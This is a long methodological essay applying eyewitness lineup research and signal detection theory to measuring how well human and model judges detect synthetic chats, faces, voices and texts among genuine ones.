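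Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, represent each lineup as a point on a plane. One axis shows the familiarity of the suspect, and the other shows the familiarity of the most familiar filler. A decision rule divides the plane into three regions, for choosing the suspect, choosing a filler and choosing nobody. If the witness uses the independent-observations rule and the innocent suspect is no more familiar on average than a filler, the threshold and d′ follow from how often witnesses choose nobody:

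c = Φ⁻¹(A^(1/N))

d′ = c − Φ⁻¹(A^(1/N) × P/A)

A is the share of culprit-absent lineups in which the witness chooses nobody, and P is the same share for culprit-present lineups. Φ⁻¹ is the function written as z in the earlier formula for d′. In the experiment by Ayala and colleagues, A was 59.5% and P was 20.4% when participants saw all six faces at once, which gives a d′ of 1.87. Wixted and Mickes got 1.96 by fitting a similar model to all the answers, including whom participants chose and how confident they were.

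Yang and colleagues also use the plane to criticise ROC curves. A witness may choose the most familiar face but base confidence on how much more familiar it is than the next one. The curve treats the less confident identifications as showing what a less cautious witness would have done, but in this case they don't. Two groups with identical memories could also produce different curves by following different rules. The same problems arise when an evaluator asks judges how sure they are that they have found the synthetic chat.

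### How many fillers?

Menne and colleagues ran two online experiments on lineup size, with three people against six in the first and two against five in the second. In all, 3,133 participants watched one of two versions of a film in which four football hooligans attack a rival fan. Each participant then saw four lineups, two with a culprit and two without. The innocent suspects were lookalike actors from the version the participant hadn't seen. When participants saw all the faces together, they answered as follows:

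| People in lineup | Culprit identified | Innocent suspect identified | Filler chosen, culprit absent | Nobody chosen, culprit absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 26% | 12% | 62% |
| 3 | 49% | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 5 | 41% | 15% | 29% | 56% |
| 6 | 37% | 11% | 33% | 56% |

Witnesses shown larger lineups identified fewer innocent suspects, but also fewer guilty ones. An identification from a larger lineup is stronger evidence of guilt. If half of all suspects are guilty, a suspect identified from a lineup of two is guilty 68% of the time, compared with 76% for a lineup of six.

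Menne and colleagues conclude that extra faces make the culprit harder to detect, perhaps because each face takes some of the witness's attention, and that extra faces also encourage guessing. Their model assumes that a witness who detects the culprit always chooses correctly, and that one who doesn't will guess, choose a suspect who stands out, or choose nobody. If the culprit seems fairly familiar but one filler happens to seem more so, the model counts this as a failure of detection. More fillers make this more likely, even if the witness's impression of the culprit is as strong as before.

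The independent-observations model leads to a different conclusion from the same data. If innocent suspects can be slightly more familiar than the fillers, the model puts the culprit about 1.2 standard deviations above the average filler in lineups of two, three, five and six. The fall in correct identifications from 55% to 37% is then about what adding fillers would produce without any loss of sensitivity. This is reassuring for an evaluator who wants to compare lineups of different sizes, although long chats are harder for a judge to remember than photographs.

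### How similar should the fillers be?

A suspect who is the only bearded man in the lineup stands out even if he is innocent. But if the fillers all look identical to him, even a witness who remembers the culprit perfectly can't tell them apart. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Lineup fairness*, studied this upper limit on similarity with computer-generated faces. A hundred students each completed 18 rounds in which they saw a face for one second, did a word puzzle for a minute and then looked for the face in a lineup of six. The faces in each lineup differed only in one, two or all three of the eyes, nose and mouth.

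| Features that varied | Target found | Somebody chosen, target absent | Partial area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 65% | 72% | 0.061 |
| Two | 76% | 35% | 0.086 |
| Three | 73% | 19% | 0.088 |

Performance was clearly worst when only one feature varied. It did not differ significantly between two and three varying features, so the exact degree of similarity may matter little across a wide range.

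The second experiment compared two ways police might choose fillers. Carlson and colleagues showed 1,965 people a film of a man stealing a purse and then a lineup of six. In some lineups, the fillers fitted a general description of the thief as a tall white man aged 20 to 30 with short hair and stubble. In others, the researchers chose fillers who resembled the suspect's photograph. With description-matched fillers, witnesses identified the thief 57% of the time and an innocent suspect 21% of the time. With suspect-matched fillers, the figures were 38% and 16%. The partial area under the ROC curve was significantly larger for description matching (0.052) than for suspect matching (0.037), so the extra correct identifications did not come only from a greater willingness to choose.

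For the synthetic chat about a router, description matching would mean choosing real chats about dropped connections with roughly the same number of messages. Suspect matching would mean choosing the real chats from the archive that most resemble the synthetic one. If the synthetic customer is unusually patient and answers every question in order, suspect matching will select the few real customers who do the same, and the judge will lose the clue that might have identified the fake.

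Even well-chosen fillers need checking, but a common check can miss problems. Researchers often show a lineup to people who haven't seen the crime, give them the description and ask them to guess the suspect. They use the answers to calculate an effective size, the number of people in the lineup who are plausible choices. One of Carlson and colleagues' description-matched lineups had an effective size of 5.09 out of 6, the highest of the four with an innocent suspect. Yet 33% of the people who had seen the film picked that suspect, more than in any of the other three. The check also missed Colloff and Wixted's unlucky mugging suspect, whom only 22.5% of the people working from a description had chosen.

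According to Yang and colleagues, a lineup is fair if the innocent suspect is no more familiar on average than the fillers, whether or not the six people look alike. Judges in blank trials used to check fillers should therefore have the same knowledge and instructions as judges in the main test. Checking only that the chats match in topic and length could miss whatever makes judges pick out one real chat as synthetic.

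### All at once or one at a time?

In a sequential lineup, the witness sees one face at a time and answers yes or no to each. Lindsay and Wells proposed this in 1985 to stop witnesses from choosing whoever looks most like the culprit. The original procedure ends at the first "yes", but many police forces now show all the faces. Diagnostic feature detection predicts that sequential lineups should be worse, because the witness can't compare the faces directly.

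Kaesler and colleagues found little sign of this in lineups that ended at the first "yes". They re-analysed 22 studies with 3,871 participants, using a separate model for sequential lineups that accounts for the stopping rule. The average d′ was 0.91 for simultaneous lineups and 0.99 for sequential ones. In their own experiment with 589 people, the values were 1.83 and 1.89. Participants were clearly more cautious with sequential lineups, needing a stronger impression before they would choose a face. Kaesler and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a simultaneous advantage too small to show up in their data.

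Wixted and Mickes report an advantage for simultaneous lineups over sequential ones in studies that showed witnesses every face. In Ayala and colleagues' laboratory experiment, which had 6,230 participants across both formats, witnesses identified 64% of culprits from simultaneous lineups and 56% from sequential ones. They misidentified innocent suspects about 7% of the time in each format. Discriminability (d′) was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones. For the Houston study, Wixted and Mickes estimate 2.93 and 2.03. That gap is much larger, but it comes from only 348 real lineups in which nobody knew for certain who was guilty.

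The laboratory difference is more convincing because of its size and because the researchers knew the right answers, though it is still fairly modest. Meyer and colleagues found no significant difference between photographs shown together and videos shown one after another. The contrast between showing items together and showing them in sequence partly disappears for long chats, which judges read in turn anyway. An evaluator can control whether judges may go back to an earlier chat and change their answer, and allowing both seems sensible.

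### What carries over to synthetic items

The most useful features to borrow from police lineups are culprit-absent lineups and the option of answering "none". Suppose judges answer "none" to 60% of six-chat lineups with no synthetic chat and 45% of those with one. The formula from Yang and colleagues converts these rates to a d′ of 0.9. The judge's caution affects both rates, so the evaluator needs both to correct for it.

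Another recommended practice that Wixted and Mickes list is to have the lineup run by an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect and so can't give the witness a hint. A computer test has no officer, but a file name or a slower loading time can still point to the synthetic chat. One person can prepare the items and another run the test, and the software should present every chat in the same way.

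The witness's task is less like the judge's. A witness compares each face with a memory of one person, and the fillers add nothing to that memory. A judge of chats usually has no particular chat in mind. The fillers are examples of what real customers write, so the judge could learn far more from them than a witness learns from strangers' faces. They could also mislead the judge if the evaluator happens to choose five unusual ones. A witness's memory should be tested only once, whereas the same judge can take part in many trials and improve with practice.

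Fillers also help the police judge how much to trust an identification when they don't know whether the suspect is guilty. In Houston, 58 witnesses made highly confident choices from simultaneous lineups, and 49 of them chose the suspect. Guessing would have given about ten. Of the 30 who chose with low confidence, six picked the suspect, and guessing would have given five. Because the police know that the fillers are innocent, these counts show that confident identifications deserve much more trust. An evaluator who made the synthetic chat, or took it from a known generator, already knows which chat is synthetic and can count right and wrong answers directly.

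A court needs to know how likely one particular suspect is to be guilty once a witness has identified them, which depends partly on how often the suspects police put in lineups are innocent. An evaluator usually wants to know how detectable a generator's chats are on average, and many eyewitness experiments use too few culprits to support that kind of average. Colloff and Wixted's first experiment had more than a thousand participants but only two culprits, and the results for the two went in opposite directions. This is another reason to use a new synthetic chat in every lineup.

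When a witness in a police lineup picks a filler, an innocent suspect avoids an accusation and the police lose little. But when a judge picks a real chat, the synthetic one goes undetected. If judges accuse a synthetic chat less often among five real ones than on its own, the reason could be siphoning alone, meaning that the real chats draw some of the accusations. Judges' ability to tell real from synthetic chats (d′) could be unchanged.

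## Do people spot a fake more easily with genuine items beside it?

Eyewitness research hasn't settled whether fillers sharpen a witness's judgment or only draw some mistaken identifications away from the suspect. With synthetic media, a researcher can test this by showing one group the fakes alone and another the same fakes beside genuine items. If the comparison helps, d′ should be higher in the second group. Gray and colleagues ran both designs with AI-generated faces, and Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, ran both with synthetic speech. Adding genuine items made little difference for faces but a substantial one for speech.

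### The same faces, alone and in pairs

Gray and colleagues used 80 photographs of real people and 80 faces made by StyleGAN3, an image generator from 2021. Some participants saw one face at a time and had up to ten seconds to call it "real" or "not real". Others saw a real and a synthetic face side by side, matched for apparent gender and ethnicity, and picked the one that was not real.

Some participants were "super-recognizers", who do exceptionally well on tests of face recognition. The rest had ordinary ability and were recruited from the same volunteer database or through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. New groups did the same tasks after five minutes of training on the flaws that generators leave. Each group had between 54 and 76 people. The last column below is the pair formula, Φ(d′/√2), applied to the d′ for single faces.

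| Group | d′, single faces | d′, pairs | Correct in pairs | Predicted from single faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognizers | 0.02 | 0.18 | 54% | 51% |
| Ordinary ability, database | −0.47 | −0.31 | 42% | 37% |
| Ordinary ability, Prolific | −0.49 | −0.32 | 42% | 36% |
| Super-recognizers, trained | 0.74 | 0.58 | 64% | 70% |
| Ordinary ability, Prolific, trained | −0.07 | −0.09 | 48% | 48% |

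In each of the three untrained groups, d′ was about 0.16 higher with pairs. Gray and colleagues did not test the difference between designs, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough test. No single group's gain is statistically significant, but the average gain across the three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.29, so it is probably not due to chance. The trained groups scored 0.09 lower with pairs on average, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.05.

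People of ordinary ability had negative d′ values, so their rise towards zero could mean that the real face made them harder to mislead, or only that their answers became more random. Trained super-recognizers had a positive d′, which fell towards zero. If pairs only made everyone's answers noisier, shrinking each d′ by about 30%, the results would look much like those in the table. Only the untrained super-recognizers differ noticeably from that pattern, and their gain could be due to chance.

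A preference for the left or right face would add this kind of noise. Gray and colleagues calculated d′ for pairs directly from the share of correct answers, which doesn't correct for such a preference. Participants also spent less time on each face when they saw pairs. Untrained Prolific participants took 1.6 seconds over a single face and 2.2 seconds over a pair, or 1.1 seconds per face. Trained super-recognizers took 4.3 seconds over a single face and 2.4 seconds per face in a pair. People who have just learned to check the teeth and the hairline may need the extra time.

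Gray and colleagues point out that accuracy on a synthetic face in a pair also depends on the real face next to it. If the real person has odd hair, a participant trained to look for odd hair will pick the wrong face. Among super-recognizers, training lowered accuracy on only three of the 80 synthetic faces when they were shown alone, but on 20 of the 80 when each was paired with a real face.

### Why 31% and 42% are not comparable

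Gray and colleagues describe accuracy as somewhat higher with pairs of faces than with single faces. Untrained Prolific participants called 31% of the synthetic faces "not real" when shown them alone and picked out 42% in pairs. But the 31% is a hit rate, and participants' tendency to answer "real" lowered it. That tendency can't lower the score in pairs, because the choice is forced.

The group's average d′ and bias imply that it also called about 46% of the real faces "not real". Its overall accuracy on single faces was therefore about 41%, almost the same as the 42% in pairs. But the same d′ produces accuracy further from 50% in pairs than on single faces. A group with a d′ of −0.49 should score only 36% in pairs, so the gain from pairing was about six percentage points, not 11 or one.

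Trained super-recognizers, by contrast, did worse on pairs than their results on single faces predict. They scored 64% in both formats. Since they had almost no bias toward answering "real" or "fake", their overall accuracy on single faces was also about 64%, and the same sensitivity (d′) should have given them 70% in pairs.

Showing a real face beside a synthetic one removed the bias towards answering "real", but people of ordinary ability still did worse than chance at picking the fake. They chose the face that looked less real, and more often than not it was the real one. Hyperrealism, where synthetic faces look more real than real ones, persists in pairs because it doesn't depend on how real a face must look before someone calls it real.

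Gray and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues, who suggest that synthetic faces seem more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and that people mistake these qualities for signs of a real person. Showing an unusual-looking real face beside the synthetic one would not correct that mistake, and could even make the synthetic face look more normal. Training did correct it, since both trained Prolific groups had a d′ close to zero.

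### Voices saying the same sentence

Mai and colleagues had 529 people listen to real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin. The synthetic clips came from VITS, a text-to-speech model that is now several years old, and each language had only one speaker. Some listeners judged 20 clips one at a time. Others heard 20 pairs, each with a real and a synthetic clip of the same sentence, and picked the fake. Everybody could replay the clips as often as they liked.

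Listeners were right about 70.4% of single clips and 85.6% of pairs. The change of format alone accounts for part of that increase. With single clips, listeners identified 73% of the fakes and mistook 32% of the real recordings for fakes. That gives a d′ of 1.07, which corresponds to an expected 78% correct in pairs. The 85.6% they achieved corresponds to a d′ of 1.50.

That comparison slightly exaggerates the benefit, because the d′ of 1.07 comes from pooling everybody's answers. If some listeners are trusting and others suspicious, pooling makes them look less sensitive than they are. If their cut-offs varied about as much as those of Gray and colleagues' untrained participants, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the typical listener's d′ for single clips would be about 1.2. The cut-offs would have to vary twice as much to account for the whole gain.

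Pairs most likely helped here because the two clips were so similar. A listener could hear how the real speaker stressed a word, then check whether the stress was the same in the other clip. In the face experiment, the two pictures showed different people, so a difference between them usually didn't help identify the fake. Mai and colleagues didn't test pairs with different sentences, so their results can't confirm this explanation. Unlimited replays may also have helped, because nobody had to remember one clip while listening to the other.

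Spotting a fake can still be hard when the real item it was made from is beside it. In *Doppelganger* (Ash, 2026), 49 people heard a real sound effect, such as a door or thunder, and a synthetic version generated from that recording. They picked the real one 71.3% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.8. A program trained on this generator's output was right every time, so the clips contained plenty of evidence that people missed. Ash also describes the synthetic versions as fooling people about 29% of the time, but that figure comes from pairs and doesn't mean that people who heard the synthetic clips alone would call 29% of them real.

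Groh and colleagues tested both formats with face-swap videos, an older kind of deepfake. *Recent Advancements In The Field Of Deepfake Detection* (2023) describes one experiment in which people saw the real and fake versions of the same video, and another in which they saw a single video. After answering, people in the second experiment learned whether a neural network had classified the video as real or fake. That could have taught them what to look for in later videos, so the experiments differ in more than whether people saw the real version beside the fake.

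*Testing Human Ability To Detect Deepfake Images of Human Faces* (2022) uses single faces instead of pairs because people usually come across faces one at a time. Mai and colleagues call their own pair test unrealistic because somebody who receives a suspicious phone call is unlikely to have a real recording of the same words. Similarly, an evaluator testing a synthetic support chat about a faulty router can find a real chat on that topic, but not a real version of the same conversation.

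### Talking to a human and a machine at once

In a Turing test, a judge chats with an unseen partner and decides whether it is human. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each judge one partner for five minutes. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave each judge two partners for five minutes, one human and one machine, and asked which was human. Going from one partner to two is the same change as going from judging single items to judging pairs.

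ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was the only chatbot used in both tests. In the 2024 two-party test, judges thought ELIZA was human 22% of the time and real people were human 67% of the time. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) had reported nearly the same rates, 22% and 66%. The 2024 rates give a d′ of about 1.2, which predicts that judges who talked to both ELIZA and a human would mistake ELIZA for the human 20% of the time. They did so 23% of the time, a d′ of about 1.05.

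Judges therefore did no better with a human partner to compare against. A comparison may still help, because judges had to split the same five minutes between two conversations, and having less to read from each partner may have cancelled out any benefit. An evaluator who gives readers a fixed amount of time faces the same trade-off, and a lineup of six chats would leave much less time for each.

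GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time in the two-party test, compared with 67% for real people. Those rates predict that judges would choose GPT-4 over a real person only about 40% of the time. In the three-party test, judges chose GPT-4o 21% of the time. This lower rate isn't evidence that the three-party format is harder for machines, because GPT-4o is a different model and Jones and Bergen used it as a baseline.

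When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a humanlike persona, judges comparing it directly with a real person picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This is hyperrealism in conversation, with a d′ of about −0.87, further below zero than for any group of face judges in the table. With the same instructions, LLaMa-3.1 was picked 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance.

### Texts tested in only one way

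Most studies of synthetic text use a single design, so they can't show how placing a real text alongside would affect the results. They do show that two tests can differ greatly even when their percentages look similar.

In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged texts one at a time, from a collection of 500 in ten genres. They were right about 59% of the time and leaned slightly towards answering "human". The human raters in *OSynth* judged 56.3% of their pairs of meeting excerpts correctly. The gap is larger than it looks, because 59% on single texts corresponds to a d′ of about 0.45, roughly twice the value for the meetings. If shown pairs, the *TURING* readers should score about 63%.

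Porada and colleagues also gave their raters excerpts that a cheaper model had written without the later rounds of revision. Raters found 43 of these 54 fakes (79.6%), a d′ of about 1.17. The same raters did the same task with both sets, so the difference of nearly one standard deviation comes from the fakes. For the main set, one language model compared each draft with a real excerpt and listed what gave the draft away, and another rewrote it, for up to five rounds. This process in effect tuned the fakes for a pair test. Even so, some raters noticed overly tidy agendas, speakers who hardly ever overlapped and unusually smooth changes of topic.

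Porada and colleagues also showed GPT-5.4 one full transcript at a time, 50 real and 50 synthetic. It called 91 of the 100 real and was right 59% of the time. They treat this as consistent with the human result, but the errors suggest something different, since all nine transcripts it called synthetic were synthetic. With no false alarms, d′ can only be estimated roughly, but the usual correction gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about 1.6, which is an extreme bias toward answering "real". A judge that sensitive should be right 84% of the time when picking the synthetic transcript from a pair.

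Fifty real transcripts aren't enough to show that GPT-5.4 never mistakes a real transcript for a fake. If it did so 6% of the time, its d′ would be only about 0.64, and it should still pick the fake from a pair 67% of the time. A strong bias can therefore hide a real ability to detect fakes. This doesn't mean that the single-item test was easier, because the model read whole transcripts and the human raters saw only 150 to 300 words.

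*Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?* (Farrell, 2026) came closer to a lineup. In Milan, 69 translators each read three printed stories in Italian, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. Farrell told them that none, some or all of the stories might be machine-generated, and they scored each from 0 (human) to 10 (machine). This was not a true reversed lineup, because the translators didn't have to pick one story and didn't know how many were synthetic. Farrell had chosen the two AI stories that students in an earlier study had most often taken for human.

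Of the 68 translators with usable answers, 11 clearly separated Moravia's story from the others and correctly identified him as the human author. Another nine also clearly separated it but thought that Moravia was the machine. Farrell calculates that a guesser would get the right answer one time in 12, so 11 or more correct answers would occur by chance only 2.5% of the time. By the same reasoning, a guesser would reverse the answer one time in 12. If all 68 had guessed, about 11 would have separated the stories in one direction or the other, but 20 did.

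That would suggest that some translators could see a difference without knowing which story was synthetic, like a judge who can answer "Which is different?" but not "Which is synthetic?" But if the translators assumed that at least one story was human, a possibility Farrell considers, about 15 should have separated the stories by chance, so 20 is not remarkable. With only one human story, it is also unclear whether the readers who saw a difference were responding to a human author or to a story from 1954.

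### Where hyperrealism appears

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Accuracy depended strongly on the generator, but faces from newer and more advanced generators were not necessarily harder to detect. So although GPT-4.5's result might suggest that hyperrealism simply increases as models improve, the evidence on faces is less clear.

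The clearest cases of hyperrealism come from the StyleGAN family. Gray and colleagues used StyleGAN3. In *When fakes feel real* (Washburn, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 147 people rated StyleGAN2 faces and photographs one at a time on a scale centred on zero, where positive numbers meant "real". Adults aged 18 to 37 rated the photographs 0.18 on average and the synthetic faces 0.43. Adults aged 60 to 89 rated the photographs 0.17 and the synthetic faces 1.28. The researchers had removed faces with obvious flaws by hand, so the result applies to the generator's better images.

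*A Study of the Human Perception of Synthetic Faces* (Shen, RichardWebster and colleagues, 2021) reports an older experiment with pairs, in which people did no better than chance. Half of the synthetic faces came from StyleGAN2 and the rest from a program that stitches together parts of real faces. Average accuracy over the 1,000 pairs was slightly below 50%, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time. This is a hint of hyperrealism, but much weaker than what Gray and colleagues found.

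Diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, can give the opposite result. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) showed 172 people real faces and faces generated by Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, one at a time. Participants judged 74% of the real faces and 43% of the synthetic ones to be real. Their accuracy was 65.5%, with a d′ of 0.85. They also found the real faces slightly less distinctive than the synthetic ones, the reverse of Miller and colleagues' account of StyleGAN faces.

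The same participants heard real voices and clones made with a commercial ElevenLabs tool, and were right only 54% of the time (d′ = 0.20). They tended to answer "real" but did not find the clones more real than the human voices. Mai and colleagues' listeners did much better with single clips, partly because they judged an older model and could replay the clips, so their scores are a poor guide to how well people detect current clones.

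Ivory and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lavan and colleagues in which people judged real voices less real when the other voices in the session were good clones than when they were more artificial text-to-speech voices. A single-item test therefore has a context too, because judges remember earlier items, and this complicates every comparison between designs. If an evaluator adds a batch of excellent synthetic chats to a test, the scores for the real chats may fall, even though no judge sees two chats side by side.

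### The judge matters more than the design

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), two groups of readers judged the same 60 articles one at a time. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. Four readers who never used language models, or never used them for writing, identified 56.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI. Five readers who often used them for writing identified 92.7% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4% of the human ones.

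These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.2 for the second. The table compares that difference with the effects of other changes researchers made while keeping the material, or in ELIZA's case the system, the same. The figures are approximate because they come from the averages or pooled answers above.

| What changed | Material | Change in d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs instead of single items, untrained judges | StyleGAN3 faces | +0.16 |
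| Pairs instead of single items, trained judges | StyleGAN3 faces | −0.09 |
| Pairs instead of single items | Synthetic speech | +0.43 |
| A human partner as well as the machine | Chats with ELIZA | −0.17 |
| Super-recognizers instead of Prolific participants | StyleGAN3 faces, either design | +0.5 |
| Five minutes of training | StyleGAN3 faces, alone | +0.4 to +0.7 |
| Five minutes of training | StyleGAN3 faces, in pairs | +0.2 to +0.4 |
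| Frequent users of language models instead of other readers | GPT-4o articles, alone | +3.1 |

The face experiments offer the fairest comparison because the same researchers varied both the judges and the design. Choosing super-recognizers as judges, or training any judges for five minutes, generally made a larger difference than showing a real face beside the fake. Training also helped about half as much when faces were shown in pairs, possibly because the practice trials showed single faces. An evaluator who used only pairs would therefore have thought the training less effective.

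The gap between readers in Russell and colleagues' study is so large partly because of how the researchers found the experts. One of the first five readers was nearly perfect, so the researchers recruited four more with similar experience. A random sample of people who write with ChatGPT might do less well. The study also had only nine readers, and all its AI articles came from models released in 2024.

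How well the experts did depended partly on which model wrote the article. One caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a later OpenAI model, and none of the o1-Pro articles written with instructions to sound more human. Another did worse on articles by Claude, apparently from relying on words that ChatGPT overuses. Over all 300 articles in five experiments, individual experts missed an average of 13% of the AI articles and mistook about 6% of the human ones for AI. The majority verdict of the five experts was wrong only once, and combining several good readers removed more errors than any design discussed here.

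Being good with language was apparently not enough to spot synthetic text. Farrell found no connection between translators' years of experience and their success, and many took correct grammar or emotional tone as evidence for the wrong conclusion. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers were suspicious of any unusual word and mistakenly thought that people make fewer grammatical errors than machines. They were nearly as confident as the experts, at 4.0 on a five-point scale compared with 4.4.

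A genuine item beside the fake can't correct a mistaken theory of this kind. People learn from experience which differences matter. For example, Guo and colleagues found that more than half of the StyleGAN3 faces they examined had patches of strange skin texture, with small ovals or diamonds that are hard to see at normal size but obvious under magnification. Somebody who knows about the texture can zoom in and check a single face, while others may never look closely enough, even with a real face next to it.

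### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed the same synthetic items alone, in pairs and in larger lineups, although such an experiment may exist. The closest is *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, in which people watched five videos, one of them a deepfake. After a warning that at least one was fake, 21.6% selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video. People could select any number of videos, so this was not a lineup and the one-in-five guessing rate doesn't apply.

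An evaluator who hasn't run the full lineup experiment has to predict its result from tests with single items or pairs. Based on their d′ for single faces, Gray and colleagues' untrained Prolific participants would be expected to find the synthetic face in 8% of lineups of six. Based on their d′ for pairs, they would be expected to find it in about 11%. Both rates are well below the 17% expected from guessing, so it hardly matters which d′ the evaluator uses.

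The choice between the single-clip and paired d′ matters more for Mai and colleagues' speech. The d′ from single clips predicts 47% accuracy in lineups of six, and the d′ from pairs predicts 61%. I would trust the lower figure, because a lineup of six needs five real clips and there was only one real recording of each sentence. The other four real clips would have to be of different sentences, so listeners couldn't compare the same words. Any benefit that depends on an exact counterpart is likely to shrink as the lineup grows.

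The experiment would be simple to run. Russell and colleagues' articles already come in pairs with the same title, so one group could read them singly, another in pairs and a third in lineups with other human articles on similar subjects. The main obstacle is the number of readers needed. If people's d′ varies as much as it did for faces, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, the experiment would need about 220 people per design for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 between two designs. Gray and colleagues had about 60. Around 30 would be enough to detect a difference as large as the one for speech.

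Another group could help to explain any difference by judging each article beside one labelled as human, a version of Colloff and Wixted's simultaneous showup. If this group did better than readers of single articles, that would be evidence that the genuine article itself had helped.

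## Does a realism rating measure the same thing as picking out the fake?

A judge's ratings of individual chats can predict how often that judge would pick out the synthetic chat from a pair. If a synthetic chat gets 2 out of 5 and a real one gets 4, the judge should name the synthetic chat when the two appear side by side. The predicted score is the share of all real-synthetic pairs in which the synthetic chat has the lower rating, with ties counted as half. This share equals the area under the ROC curve, a result known as the area theorem.

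### The area theorem

Suppose a judge rates 100 synthetic and 100 real chats from 1 (certainly synthetic) to 5 (certainly real). Each row of the table also gives the hit and false-alarm rates the judge would have if they labeled every chat with that rating or lower as synthetic.

| Rating | Synthetic chats | Real chats | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20% | 5% |
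| 2 | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 90% | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 100% | 100% |

There are 10,000 ways to pair a synthetic chat with a real one. The synthetic chat has the lower rating in 6,050 of them, the higher rating in 2,075 and the same rating in 1,875. If the judge picks the lower-rated chat as the fake and guesses at random on ties, its expected score is 69.9%. Plotting the last two columns against each other from zero, with straight lines between the points, gives a curve with an area of 0.699 under it.

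To see why the two numbers agree, pick a real chat at random and set the judge's cut-off at exactly how fake that chat seems. The false-alarm rate is then the share of real chats that seem more fake than this one. Because the choice was random, that share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, just as a runner chosen at random is equally likely to have finished in any position. The height of the curve at that point is the share of synthetic chats that seem more fake than the chosen real one. Averaging this height over all the real chats gives the area under the curve. It also gives the chance that a random synthetic chat seems more fake than a random real one, which is the expected score in a pair test. With S and R for the two impressions,

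area = ∫ H dF = P(S > R)

Even if the ratings don't follow a bell curve, they predict lineup scores as long as the judge always picks the lowest-rated chat and breaks ties at random. In the example, the judge should find the fake in 56% of lineups of three and 38% of lineups of six.

Ties are a weak point because a judge who rated two chats 3 may still notice a difference when seeing them together. If the judge broke every tie correctly, the pair score would be 79% instead of 70%.

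The prediction also requires each chat to make the same impression in both tasks. It may not if people notice something only by comparing items, as Mai and colleagues' listeners probably did when they heard a real and a cloned voice say the same sentence.

The judge must also use the scale consistently. Suppose a judge with a d′ of 1 is more generous on some occasions than on others, and these shifts have a standard deviation as large as that of the impressions. The area then falls from 76% to 69%. A pair test avoids this problem because the judge is equally generous or harsh toward both chats. Pooling ratings from generous and harsh judges also lowers the area, so it is better to calculate the area for each judge and then average the results.

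Giving the same people both tasks would test the link directly. In 1995, Burgess compared observers' ratings of medical images with their forced choices among several locations. An evaluator could have each judge rate 50 real and 50 synthetic chats, then a week later pick the synthetic chat from each of a set of pairs made from new chats. A pair score well above the area under the ROC curve from the ratings would suggest that comparison helps, while a score well below it would point to position bias or fatigue.

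### Simulated users, rated and detected

User simulators are language models that play the human side of a conversation, which lets developers train or test an assistant without recruiting people. Several studies from 2026 both rate the simulators and check whether a judge can tell them from real users.

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator of the same name on human conversations and compared it with others on the SimulatorArena benchmark. A judge rated from 1 to 5 how closely each simulator matched real users in writing style and interaction style. The judge also tried to tell human conversations from simulated ones. Phan and colleagues report how far the judge's accuracy was from 50%. The table's accuracy figures are calculated from that distance, on the assumption that the judge was right more often than wrong.

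| Simulator | Writing style | Interaction style | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMESIS-9B | 3.70 | 3.73 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.92 | 3.90 | 92.3% |
| Ditto-8B | 3.23 | 3.16 | 93.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.33 | 2.65 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 98.7% |

The judge had the most trouble telling MIMESIS from a human, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 were rated closer to human style. The difference in the judge's accuracy on MIMESIS and Claude Opus 5 is not large compared with the variation between runs. The result for GPT-5.5 is much clearer. It had nearly the highest style ratings, yet the judge detected it more reliably than Qwen3.5-9B, whose ratings were more than a point lower.

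This doesn't contradict the area theorem, which requires ratings of real conversations as well. The benchmark only rates how similar a simulated conversation is to a particular human one. Two real customers with the same broken router might match each other no better than 3.7, and without ratings of such pairs, nobody can draw the ROC curve.

Reporting the distance from 50% also hides hyperrealism. If a judge mistook a simulator for the human nearly every time, the distance would be as large as for an obvious fake.

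Ratings and detection agree better in *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Annotators read 64 transcripts, of which 16 came from real users, 16 from the full PersonaForge simulator and 32 from two reduced versions of it. For each transcript, they decided whether the user was real or an AI and gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including naturalness and human-like imperfection. They called 75% of the real users human and 72% of those played by the full simulator. Their accuracy was 51.6%, and the simulator's average ratings were within 0.25 of the real users' on all five qualities.

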